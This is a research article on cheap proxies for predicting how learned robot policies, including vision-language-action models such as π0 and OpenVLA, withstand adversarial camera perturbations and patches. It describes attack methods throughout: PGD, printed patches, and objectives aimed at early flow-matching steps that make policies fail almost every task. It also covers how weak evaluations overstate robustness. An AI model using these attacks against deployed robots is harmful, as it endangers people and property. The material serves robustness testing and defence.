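# Cheap Pre-Deployment Proxies for the Adversarial Robustness of Learned Robot Policies

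## Robot policies, adversarial inputs and what a proxy must predict

A robot policy is a trained neural network that maps camera images, the robot's own state (such as its joint angles) and sometimes a written instruction to the robot's next actions. Its adversarial robustness is how well it still completes its task when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A policy can succeed in nearly every ordinary trial and still fail when an attacker changes the camera image in a way a person would hardly notice. Measuring how badly it fails takes optimised attacks and many complete task runs, so developers have reason to look for a proxy, a measurement that takes less work and predicts the results of those attacks. Most proxies use random noise or the network's internal features.

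In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked policies for a simulated robot arm that must lift a soda can out of a large bin and put it into a smaller one. One camera in front of the arm and another on its wrist each supply an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Suppose an attacker can access these images and change any pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

### From image to movement

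The policy's encoder turns each image of the can into a vector of features. The policy joins these features to the arm's joint readings and passes them to the action head, which outputs the next action. On the can task, an action is seven numbers, typically three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one that opens or closes it. A low-level controller converts them into motor commands, the arm moves, the cameras take new images and the cycle starts again. This is a closed loop, because every output changes the next input.

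Many recent policies output several actions at once, called an action chunk. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the network predicts a sequence of future actions, the robot carries out a fixed number of them without any new camera input, and the network then predicts again from new images.

Most policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from demonstrations. People operate the robot, a recorder stores each image with the operator's action, and training adjusts the network to match those actions. The simplest version minimises the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. This works badly when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half of them steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which steers the robot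 into the obstacle.

Diffusion policies avoid the averaging. The network starts with a random action sequence and removes noise from it step by step, guided by the image features, until the sequence is usable. Different starting noise can lead to the left-hand or the right-hand route. Flow-matching policies also start from random numbers, but the network learns a velocity field that carries them to an action, often in fewer steps. The flow-matching policy in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) takes ten steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions and controls robots at up to 50 actions per second.

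π0 is also a vision-language-action (VLA) model: a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and steered by a written instruction such as "put the can in the small bin". Its developers joined a 3-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from images and text, to a new 300-million-parameter network for actions. Earlier VLA models produced actions as tokens, the way a language model produces words. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a shift since then towards diffusion and flow-based action heads. A newer relative, the world-action model, predicts future images along with the actions, as the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) explains.

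Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, that VLA developers usually freeze the pretrained encoder or adjust it only lightly, to preserve what it has learned. This matters for proxy testing because two VLA models with quite different action heads may share nearly the same encoder and any weaknesses it has.

### Adversarial inputs and the attacker's means

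An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. Research on such inputs began with image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended it to policies that play Atari games. In many cases, changing pixel values by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut a policy's score by at least half, though a change that small would be lost in rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) credits Kos and Song with the same step at the same time. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) traces how researchers later extended the attacks to imitation-learned, diffusion and VLA policies.

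Every attack presupposes a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For small changes spread over the whole image, the main assumption is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. That is about 3% of the full range in either direction, and roughly half the budget that Kalra and colleagues used. One colour image of the can has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, raising some and lowering others. In symbols, the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ.

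The standard method for spending this budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness research. The attacker first chooses a loss L that measures how wrong the policy's output is. For the can, L could be the squared distance between the action on the altered image and the action on the clean one. The attacker then repeats a single update:

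δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the error. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the clip operation cuts back any value that has left the budget. With α = 2/255, a red value of 120 that the attacker raises at every step reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. If the clean action serves as the reference, the error and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so the attacker has to start from a random point inside the budget. Huang and colleagues used PGD's one-step predecessor, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes each value by the full budget.

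PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not provably the most damaging one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from many random starting points and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that other methods using the same gradient information would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated, much more damaging perturbations might exist. So although PGD is a good search method, a policy that withstands it could still fail under a perturbation it missed.

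Computing a new δ for every camera image also takes time and requires gradients while the robot is moving. Kalra and colleagues avoided this by optimising a single δ, called a universal perturbation, over the demonstration images in advance and adding it to every frame.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may instead change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region, either by editing the digital image or by printing the pattern and placing it in the scene. In the soda can example, the patch might be a sticker on the table beside the bin. Because the camera will view the sticker from changing distances and angles, attackers optimise its average effect over many simulated views. A sticker can also worsen a policy's performance just by covering things up, so the simulated tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) include an unoptimised patch as a control.

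An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights and must either send inputs to the policy and observe its outputs, or build the attack on another policy and hope that it transfers. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) examines such transfer for physical patches. Kalra and colleagues call the intermediate case grey-box access, where the attacker knows the training algorithm and the architecture but not the weights. A developer testing its own policy has the weights, so it can run white-box attacks that an outsider might be unable to run.

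### One changed action and a failed task

There are two quite different ways to score the damage. The action shift is the distance between the actions a policy outputs on a clean input and on the changed input, measured at one step:

action shift = ‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖

Here π is the policy and x is the clean input. Measuring the shift requires only stored images, not a robot or simulator. The units need some care because the action's seven numbers mix distances, angles and a gripper command. With diffusion and flow-matching policies, the tester must also use the same starting noise for both inputs, or part of the shift will come from the policy's own randomness.

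The closed-loop success rate is the share of complete task runs that succeed when each action changes what the cameras record next. A large action shift does not necessarily lower this rate. Suppose a gripper is reaching for a can and an attack displaces each commanded movement by 4 mm. If the direction of the displacement varies, the errors partly cancel, and the policy may correct what remains once the next images show the gripper off course. If the displacement is always to the left and nothing corrects it, the gripper is 4 cm off after ten steps and misses the can. Timing also matters, because a 4 mm error that is harmless in mid-air may cause a miss at the moment of grasping.

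Papers report closed-loop results in several forms. Li and colleagues define the performance drop as the clean success rate minus the success rate under attack, divided by the clean success rate. A policy that falls from 90% to 45% therefore has the same performance drop as one that falls from 20% to 10%. They define the attack success rate as the share of attacks that cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour, which can include failures that would have happened anyway. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, for example, even the unattacked policy has an attack success rate above zero. The success rates with and without attack, reported side by side, are harder to misread.

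### Ranking, success rate or pass mark

A full adversarial evaluation runs several kinds of optimised attack, tuned to the policy, and measures the policy's closed-loop success rate. A proxy is a substitute for this evaluation, but people who propose proxies do not always say which part of the result they hope to predict. It could be how several policies rank by robustness, the success rate of one policy under attack, or only whether that policy meets some minimum.

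In an example with invented figures, a team has five policies for the can task. It has run the full evaluation at 8/255 on all five, so it knows how robust each one is. It has also run a random-noise test, which adds noise chosen without regard to the policy to the input images and measures the average action shift. A smaller shift should mean a steadier policy.

| Policy | Success rate under attack | True rank | Action shift under random noise | Rank by proxy |
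|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 55% | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| C | 41% | 3 | 0.03 | 2 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 0.09 | 4 |
| E | 8% | 5 | 0.14 | 5 |

Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two orders agree. For n policies without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. In the table, only B and C have swapped places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

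A Spearman's ρ of 0.9 is weak evidence for a proxy when it comes from only five policies. Five policies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 5 of those give a ρ of 0.9 or more, so a proxy that ranked policies at random would do this well about once in 24 attempts. If a researcher tried ten such proxies, independent of one another, on the same five policies, the chance that at least one would reach 0.9 is about one in three.

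Rank correlation also does not measure how high the success rates are. If every success rate in the table were divided by ten, ρ would still be 0.9, but the best policy would complete only 7% of its runs. To predict the success rate itself, the team would have to fit a curve from proxy score to success rate on policies with known results, then check it on policies left out of the fit. The natural measure of error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and measured rates.

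Suppose the team will deploy only policies that succeed in at least half of their runs under attack. A and B qualify; C, D and E are too fragile. The team also sets a cut-off for the proxy and clears every policy with an action shift below 0.04, which means A and C. Policy C is a false negative, a fragile policy that the test missed. Policy B is a false positive, a sound policy that the test flagged. The false-negative rate, the share of fragile policies that the team clears, is one in three here, and half of the cleared policies are fragile, even though ρ is 0.9. A stricter cut-off of 0.025 would flag C too, leaving only A cleared.

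A false negative is worse than a false positive because it puts a fragile policy into use. A false positive sends a sound policy to a full evaluation that it would pass or, at worst, gets it discarded. Deciding whether to deploy a policy without further tests therefore requires the false-negative rate, and a good ρ is no substitute. A good ρ may be enough for choosing which three of twenty candidates to attack properly.

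### Accuracy, cost and coverage

It makes sense to judge any proxy by three criteria. One is accuracy, meaning agreement with full adversarial evaluation. The right measure of accuracy depends on the proxy's purpose: rank correlation for ordering policies, the gap in percentage points for predicting success rates, and the false-negative rate for applying a pass mark. In each case, the agreement should hold on policies that were not used to choose the proxy or its cut-off.

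Testing a policy's robustness takes computing time and task runs, and it requires access to things such as the weights, a simulator or a physical robot. Optimised attacks are demanding mainly because testers must repeat both the gradient steps and the task runs for every new setting. A proxy is useful if it avoids at least one of these.

Coverage is the range of attack types, tasks and conditions that a test gives information about. For example, a check on the encoder alone gives no information about faults in the action head. The evidence behind a proxy can also be narrow. Li and colleagues observe that most of the attack and defence studies in their survey mainly target one VLA model, OpenVLA, and a proxy that works for OpenVLA may not work for a flow-matching policy like π0. Similarly, a perfect ranking of five can-lifting policies at 8/255 would not establish how the same five would perform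 against a sticker on the table.

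## What full adversarial evaluation involves and costs

To measure the can-lifting policy's adversarial robustness, a team has to decide what the attacker may do, choose a quantity for the attack to maximise, tune the attack, run the whole task many times and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Several of these choices can shift the measured success rate by tens of percentage points. A proxy's accuracy is its agreement with that rate, so a poor evaluation can make a proxy look better or worse than it is.

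### Choosing the attacker and the objective

Within the threat model, even the choice of which cameras to attack makes a large difference. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that receives images from a main camera and a wrist camera. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. On the suite of long tasks, the unattacked policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs. A patch in the main camera's view cut this to 68.4% and a patch in the wrist camera's view to 48.2%, but patches in both views cut it to 10.0%. If the two patches had acted independently, about 35% of runs would still have succeeded, so testing one camera at a time would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

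The evaluation also needs an unoptimised patch as a control. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a patch of random noise covering 5% of the image lowered OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 68.8% to 49.0%, while the best optimised patch lowered it to 32.9%. More than half of the optimised patch's damage therefore came from having any patch in the image.

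A policy that rarely succeeds without an attack is poorly suited to adversarial evaluation. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) left a simulated can-picking task out of its comparison because the policy completed only 10% of its unattacked runs. A PGD attack raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, apparently by disrupting whatever had been making the policy fail.

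An attacker wants to maximise the chance that the task fails, but failure depends on hundreds of movements and on the physics of the scene, and there is usually no gradient from the task's outcome back to the image pixels. Attackers therefore maximise a quantity that they can compute at a single step and expect to lead to failure. For a policy with continuous actions, this can be the action shift. For DeepThinkVLA, which outputs actions as tokens, Trinh and colleagues instead maximised the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens it would have chosen on the clean image. Even a full evaluation therefore relies on a proxy, but it also runs the complete task to check whether maximising that proxy caused failure.

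A badly chosen attack objective can make a fragile policy look almost immune. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0 with a patch over the gripper that covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image. They optimised each patch to change the velocity field at one of the policy's ten flow-matching steps. Patches optimised for any of the first six steps made the robot fail at essentially every task it could otherwise do. Patches optimised for any of the last four hardly ever caused failures, despite having the same size, position and optimisation budget.

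Attacking more steps at once did not help either. The patch aimed at the first step alone had an average attack success rate of 99.8% across the four LIBERO suites, compared with 77.5% for one aimed at the first three steps together. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, which partly cancel when summed because a pixel change that increases the error at one step can reduce it at another. An evaluator who used only the three-step patch, reasonably assuming it was stronger, would have overestimated π0's robustness.

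### Tuning until more effort stops helping

An attack also has its own settings, such as the step size and the number of steps. If the step size is too small, the optimisation ends before the patch is as damaging as it could be. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested this for a published patch attack on diffusion policies, using the can task. It varied only the step size, keeping the number of training passes, the random seed and the batch size fixed, and ran the task 200 times for each resulting patch.

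He repeated the test on a policy defended by retraining its encoder on images containing the published patch, so that their features stay close to those of the clean images. The last column below gives the share of the lost success that the defence restored.

| Step size of the attack | Success without defence | Success with defence | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (published setting) | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44% |
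| 0.0005 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.0015 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7% |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7% |

The attack stops improving at a step size of about 0.0005, five times the published value. The defended policy fails about nine times in ten against this tuned attack, although the defence looks like a substantial success at the published step size.

Jiang also found out why. The retrained encoder was less sensitive. Its gradient had shrunk to 11–21% of its original size, depending on the task, and the same patch moved its features only 15–28% as far. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient ten times smaller still produces a full-sized step. The new encoder would have looked several times steadier than the old one in a quick test of feature shift with that one patch, but the tuned attack would still have defeated it.

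The evaluator also needs to try different numbers of attack steps. In a second attack, Jiang changed pixel values in some of the camera frames by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 8/255. The policy's success rate was 78% after 50 PGD steps, 56% after 200 and 64% after 500. The rise from 56% to 64% is probably noise, since repeating one of his 50-run tests with the same seeds changed the result by 8 percentage points. He settled on 200 steps.

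A strong attack can also reduce every policy's success to zero, which makes comparison impossible. When Jiang applied the 200-step attack to a different kind of policy, success fell to zero with and without the protection he was testing, so he cut the attack to 20 steps. Similarly, if all five can policies in the earlier example scored 0% at 8/255, there would be no ranking for a proxy to match. Lowering the perturbation budget to 4/255 or 2/255 seems a better remedy than using fewer steps, because the result of an unfinished attack at 8/255 depends mostly on where the evaluator stopped. A well-tuned attack at 2/255 still measures robustness to a definite threat.

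Evaluators have to optimise the attack again for each policy. Zhang and colleagues first tested a defended version of OpenVLA-OFT with patches optimised against the undefended one, and the defended policy succeeded in 85.2% of runs on the long tasks. They then ran another 50,000 optimisation steps to make patches for the defended version, and its success rate fell to 43.8%. If a team optimises its attack on policy A and reuses it on B to E, policy A will tend to look the most fragile simply because the attack was made for it.

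A full evaluation also needs more than one kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of OpenVLA trained to resist one patch attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs on one suite under that attack, but in only 2.8% under a patch designed to disrupt the model's attention. The strength of the optimiser can also change how policies rank by robustness. Two of the policies that Trinh and colleagues tested swap places when ten-step PGD replaces its one-step predecessor.

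A policy may also look robust only because gradients do not reach the image properly, for example because part of the software blocks them. Evaluators therefore check that the gradient is not zero and try at least one attack that does not use gradients. Computing the gradients can take substantial engineering work. One policy in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* passes its internal state through the same layers twelve times before acting, and Trinh and colleagues had to use a memory-saving technique to compute gradients through all twelve passes.

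### Complete runs and their margins of error

Once the attack is ready, the evaluator runs the task from many starting positions and counts successes. If n runs are independent and a share p of them succeed, the usual 95% interval extends above and below p by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 50 runs at 50% success, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.139, or about 14 percentage points. The policy's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs:

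| Runs | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |

The margin for a comparison is wider, because both rates are uncertain. With 50 runs each for two policies near 50%, it is about ±20 points. In the earlier example, policies B and C scored 55% and 41% under attack, so 50 runs each would not have established which was more robust. The team would need about 200 runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With too few runs, even a perfect proxy will seem to make mistakes, because the measured ranks it is judged against depend partly on chance.

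Pairing runs helps when the policies can face the same conditions. The evaluator starts both policies from the same positions with the same random seeds, then looks at the pairs in which only one succeeded. In one of Jiang's comparisons between two versions of a policy under attack, both versions had the same outcome in 112 of 200 pairs. In the other 88, one version succeeded 78 times and the other 10 times, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

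The formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. It gives a policy that fails all 50 runs a margin of zero, which implies that the policy can never succeed. But a policy with a true success rate of 5.8% would still fail all 50 runs in about 1 in 20 such evaluations. Other intervals, such as the exact binomial interval, handle these cases properly.

A larger problem is that runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Trinh and colleagues ran every condition 600 times, with five runs for each of three seeds on each of 40 LIBERO tasks. They then grouped the runs into 12 cells, one for each combination of suite and seed, and estimated the margin by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the cells. For DeepThinkVLA under PGD, at 49.8% success, this gave ±11 points, whereas the simple formula gives ±4. The bootstrap margin is wider because success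 varied so much between suites, from 18% on the suite of long tasks to 67% on the suite that varies the objects. The ±4 margin is about right if only those 40 tasks matter, but estimating success on new kinds of task requires the wider margin, and even that rests on only four suites.

These intervals don't account for the choice of attack. The 18.5% in Jiang's first row has a margin of about 5 points, but the tuned attack gave 3.0%, well outside that margin. More runs of the original attack would have narrowed the interval but kept it centered near 18.5%.

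### The bill in GPU-hours and robot time

Trinh and colleagues ran 909 experiments, which took about 635 GPU-hours on A100s, a type of data-centre processor. That is 26 days of continuous work on one GPU, or a little over three days on eight. The experiments covered three policies, with noise and gradient attacks at several strengths, and tested two monitoring methods. This amount of computing is modest for an organisation that trains large VLA models, but a developer who wanted the same information about every new version of a policy would have to repeat much of it each time.

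Full adversarial evaluation is slow largely because the attack computes a new perturbation for the camera images as the robot moves. Trinh and colleagues found that a run took about 2.5 times as long under the one-step gradient attack as it did without an attack, and about ten times as long under ten-step PGD. If an unattacked run takes 30 seconds, 600 runs take five GPU-hours without an attack and 50 under PGD. Testing two more perturbation budgets brings the PGD total to 150 GPU-hours for one policy, before any tuning.

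Patches and universal perturbations add little time to each run, but optimising them beforehand can take a long time. Zhang and colleagues spent 50,000 steps on each camera's patch, and tuning multiplies that work. Jiang's table required training a separate patch for each step size, then 200 runs with the defence and 200 without it. A better objective sometimes also reduces computation. Tae and Lee needed to compute only one of π0's ten steps for their strongest patch, which they estimate made the optimisation ten times less computationally intensive.

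Testing on a physical robot is demanding mainly because it takes time. Zhang and colleagues tested π0 policies against printed patches on a PiPER tabletop arm, running 100 trials for each task and condition. They varied object positions, camera viewpoints and sensing conditions.

| Task | Success without patch | Success with printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% |
| Open drawer | 70% | 22% |
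| Stack cube | 64% | 18% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% |

With 400 trials, the simple formula gives margins of error of about 5 and 4 points for the two averages, so sampling error does not explain the drop of nearly 48 points. The drop is also good evidence that these patches still work when they are printed and seen through a real camera from changing viewpoints.

The full experiment, including three kinds of defended policy, comprised at least 2,000 trials. At two minutes each, including the time to put the objects back, 2,000 trials would occupy the robot, and probably a person beside it, for 67 hours. More GPUs can speed up a simulated evaluation, but speeding up a physical one requires more robots, rooms and people. The trials also covered only one type of attack, and equally precise physical results for three types would require about three times as many attacked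 trials.

### How π0.5 can be both robust and fragile

Two studies of π0.5, the successor to π0, show how much the result can depend on the attack. Pang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no access to the policy but has PaliGemma, the public vision-language model underlying π0.5. They optimised patches to disrupt PaliGemma's image processing, then placed them at random positions in π0.5's camera views. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs without a patch, 94.6% with random-noise patches and 92.2% to 93.9% with optimised patches. Optimising the patches therefore lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points compared with random noise.

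Tae and Lee assumed an attacker with access to π0.5's weights and reached the opposite conclusion. They report that their patch, optimised against the policy's first flow-matching step and fixed over the gripper, makes π0.5 fail essentially all the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Pang and colleagues measured how well an attack transfers from PaliGemma to π0.5. Their attack did not use π0.5's own gradient, so the result doesn't show how π0.5 would respond to one that does. They point out that training π0.5 changed many of PaliGemma's parameters, which may have shifted its internal features so much that a pattern designed to disrupt the old ones does little more harm than noise. Their attack was much more effective against OpenVLA, whose training seems to have preserved more of its original model.

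The position of the patch probably matters too. A patch that may appear anywhere has to work in every position, and it will often land on an unimportant part of the background. Tae and Lee's patch was always in the same place in the wrist image, next to whatever the robot was trying to grasp. The two studies also differ in the attacker's knowledge and the objective, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

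Pang and colleagues also suggest that flow matching protects π0.5 because its repeated steps smooth out errors before they reach the action. This looks doubtful as a general rule. When Tae and Lee let the patch affect only one early step and used the clean image for all the others, the error shrank at first and then grew about threefold. The repeated steps may well smooth out errors that were not designed to survive them, but that is little reassurance against an attacker who designs errors to do so.

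A separate white-box study, *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), supports the pessimistic view of π0.5. Its attack changed the whole camera image instead of adding a patch, and ran 40 PGD steps each time the policy planned new movements. At a budget of 3/255, the policy failed almost every time. At 1/255, maximising only the change in the final actions lowered the success rate by 17 points, while maximising both that and the change in the velocity field at every flow-matching step lowered it by 38 points with the same number of PGD steps.

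This evidence comes from a few tasks in one benchmark and assumes an attacker who can edit the live camera feed, which is difficult outside a laboratory. The result also differs from Tae and Lee's finding that including more steps weakens a patch. The two results could both hold, because a patch is a fixed pattern that must work on every image, while the perturbation here is computed afresh each time. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the best objective for one attack is also the best for another.

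Suppose a team validates a proxy using Pang and colleagues' transferred patches as the full evaluation. Under the patches that combined both attack objectives, the task success rate was about 33% for OpenVLA, 46% for UniVLA, another VLA model built on the same original model, and 94% for π0.5. Any proxy that rated π0.5 the steadiest and OpenVLA the least steady would have a perfect rank correlation with these results. The team might then clear π0.5 for use, although an attacker with its weights could make it fail nearly every time.

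A proxy validated against a weak attack might still correctly predict which policies resist patches made without access to them, and such patches could be the main threat to a robot whose weights are well guarded. But that validation doesn't show whether the proxy predicts robustness to stronger attacks. Its accuracy figure means little unless the researchers also report how far the policies' task success fell as they strengthened the attack, and whether it had stopped falling when they took their measurements.

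## Why random noise and worst-case changes differ

Random noise is the simplest substitute for an optimised attack because it needs no gradients or tuning. But it usually shifts a policy's action far less than an attack of the same size. Simple arithmetic explains most of this gap and also shows when noise can still rank policies correctly.

### The gap for one number in the action

Take one of the seven numbers in the can policy's action, the sideways movement of the gripper, and call it a(x). For small changes to the image, a smooth network behaves almost linearly:

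a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_Dδ_D

D is the number of pixel values in the image. Each sensitivity wᵢ is how much the movement changes per unit change in pixel value i. Together, these sensitivities form the vector w, the gradient of the movement with respect to the image.

In the simplest noise test, the tester raises or lowers each pixel value by ε, using a separate coin flip for each. Each term in the sum is then +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability, so the terms largely cancel. The total shift has mean zero and, because the variances of independent terms add, a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + w_D²).

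An attacker with the weights knows the sign of every wᵢ. The attacker can raise the values with positive sensitivity by ε and lower the others by ε, so that every term pushes the gripper the same way. The shift is then ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_D|. If the policy were exactly linear, no perturbation within the budget could shift the movement further.

The worst case is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as the typical effect of noise. This ratio is 1 if only one pixel value matters and √D if all of them matter equally. If the sensitivities look like draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is close to √(2D/π). A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has D = 49,152, which gives a ratio of about 177. So if noise at 8/255 typically moves the gripper command by 0.05 mm, the worst perturbation of the same size moves it by nearly 9 mm. For the can policy's smaller images, the ratio is about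 116.

Uniform noise between −ε and ε widens the gap from 177 to about 306, because its standard deviation is only ε/√3. But an action has several numbers, each with its own w, and one perturbation can't push them all as far as possible at once, which narrows the gap. The formula also describes only the slope at the original image. A real network's slope changes with the image, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

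### Why more random draws do not help

A tester could make many random draws and keep the most damaging one. But the sum of many small random terms is approximately normal, and the largest of N normal draws is typically no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean:

| Random draws | Largest shift, in standard deviations | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.1% |
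| 1 million | 5.3 | 3.0% |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 3.6% |

Reaching 177 standard deviations would require ln N to be near 15,600, so N would have about 6,800 digits. The required N is actually even larger, because the normal approximation overstates how often extreme sums occur. The chance of drawing the exact worst pattern of signs is 1 in 2^49,152.

Stronger noise doesn't solve the problem either. Noise 177 times as large as 8/255 would change pixel values by about 1,400 steps on a scale of only 255, and it would hide the can long before reaching that size.

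The gap widens further over several steps, because the shifts from random noise vary in direction and partly cancel. If every image gets new noise and nothing corrects the shifts, ten typical shifts of 0.05 mm add up to about 0.16 mm, while ten worst-case shifts in the same direction add up to almost 9 cm.

### When noise can still rank policies

A proxy that only has to rank policies doesn't need to reproduce the size of the worst case. The worst-case shift equals the typical noise shift multiplied by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, so if this ratio is the same for every policy, noise ranks them correctly. The ratio can vary a little without changing the order. In the earlier table of five invented policies, noise shifted B's actions by 0.05 and C's by 0.03, yet C was more fragile. In the linear model, this can happen only if C's ratio is more than 1.7 times B's.

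Ratios could differ by much more than that. Suppose two policies both have ‖w‖₂ = 1. The first is equally sensitive to all 49,152 pixel values, with a sensitivity of about 0.0045 to each. The second has a sensitivity of 0.1 to each of just 100 values, perhaps those showing the can's edge, and none to the rest.

| Change to the image | Shift, sensitive to all values | Shift, sensitive to 100 values |
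|---|---|---|
| Random signs of size ε (typical shift) | ε | ε |
| Worst case within budget ε | 222ε | 10ε |
| Worst case when the attacker may change any 100 values by c each | 0.45c | 10c |

The two policies score the same under random noise, but an attacker allowed to change the whole image within the budget can shift the first policy's action about 22 times as far as the second's. The last row roughly models a patch, if the 100 sensitive values lie close together. In that row, the second policy's action shifts 22 times as far as the first's. A score based on this noise alone could not predict both results.

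Real policies probably lie between these extremes. A tester who has a policy's weights can find out where it lies with one gradient computation on a stored image, which gives both ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ at that image. If their ratio hardly varies across the candidates, ranking them by noise is reasonable for attacks on the whole image, but if it varies several-fold, the ranking will probably contain mistakes.

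The difficulty disappears if the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, instead of the largest change to any pixel value. The most an attacker can then change a linear policy's output is the budget multiplied by ‖w‖₂, and testing with random noise measures ‖w‖₂. Much of the theory uses Euclidean length, so its conclusions about noise can look more reassuring than is justified when the budget limits the change to each pixel.

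### Two readings of the same geometry

An image classifier's answer changes when the image crosses a decision boundary. A worst-case change takes the shortest route to that boundary, while random noise moves the image in a random direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the random route is about √d times as long if the boundary is flat enough, where d is the number of pixel values. This is because a step in a random direction moves the image only about 1/√d as far along the shortest route.

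They also examined what they call semi-random noise, in which an attacker finds the best perturbation that combines m randomly chosen directions. The factor falls to √(d/m), so when m is one hundredth of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. For a 128 by 128 image, optimising over combinations of about 490 random directions reduces the factor from 222 to 10. A little optimisation therefore removes most of the gap that remains after extra random draws.

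Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four classifiers, averaging over 1,000 images for each. For values of m down to a hundredth of d, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction, and within 4% for the two larger networks. This is good evidence for semi-random noise but weaker evidence for purely random noise (m = 1), because the proof for that case requires a much flatter boundary and they illustrated it with a single photograph.

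Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the theory to other ways of measuring a perturbation in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They found that for a per-pixel budget, the factor is on the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the same ratio as above, and falls to 1 for a classifier that uses only one input value. For Euclidean length, it is on the order of √d for every linear classifier.

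These results can sound like an argument against noise testing: a classifier may withstand a lot of noise and still have an error very close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the geometry the other way. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise determines exactly how far away the nearest error is:

distance to nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

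Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, μ is the share of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

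To test this on neural networks, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors for each image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the straight-line prediction, so adversarial examples were about as near as one would expect from the networks' errors in noise. This is encouraging for using noise as a proxy, but they measured Euclidean distance, and the two-policy counterexample can't arise with that measure.

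Training networks on noisy images raised the noise level they could tolerate more than it raised their distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, raised the distance more. If only some candidate policies were trained with image noise, a noise test is therefore likely to favour them.

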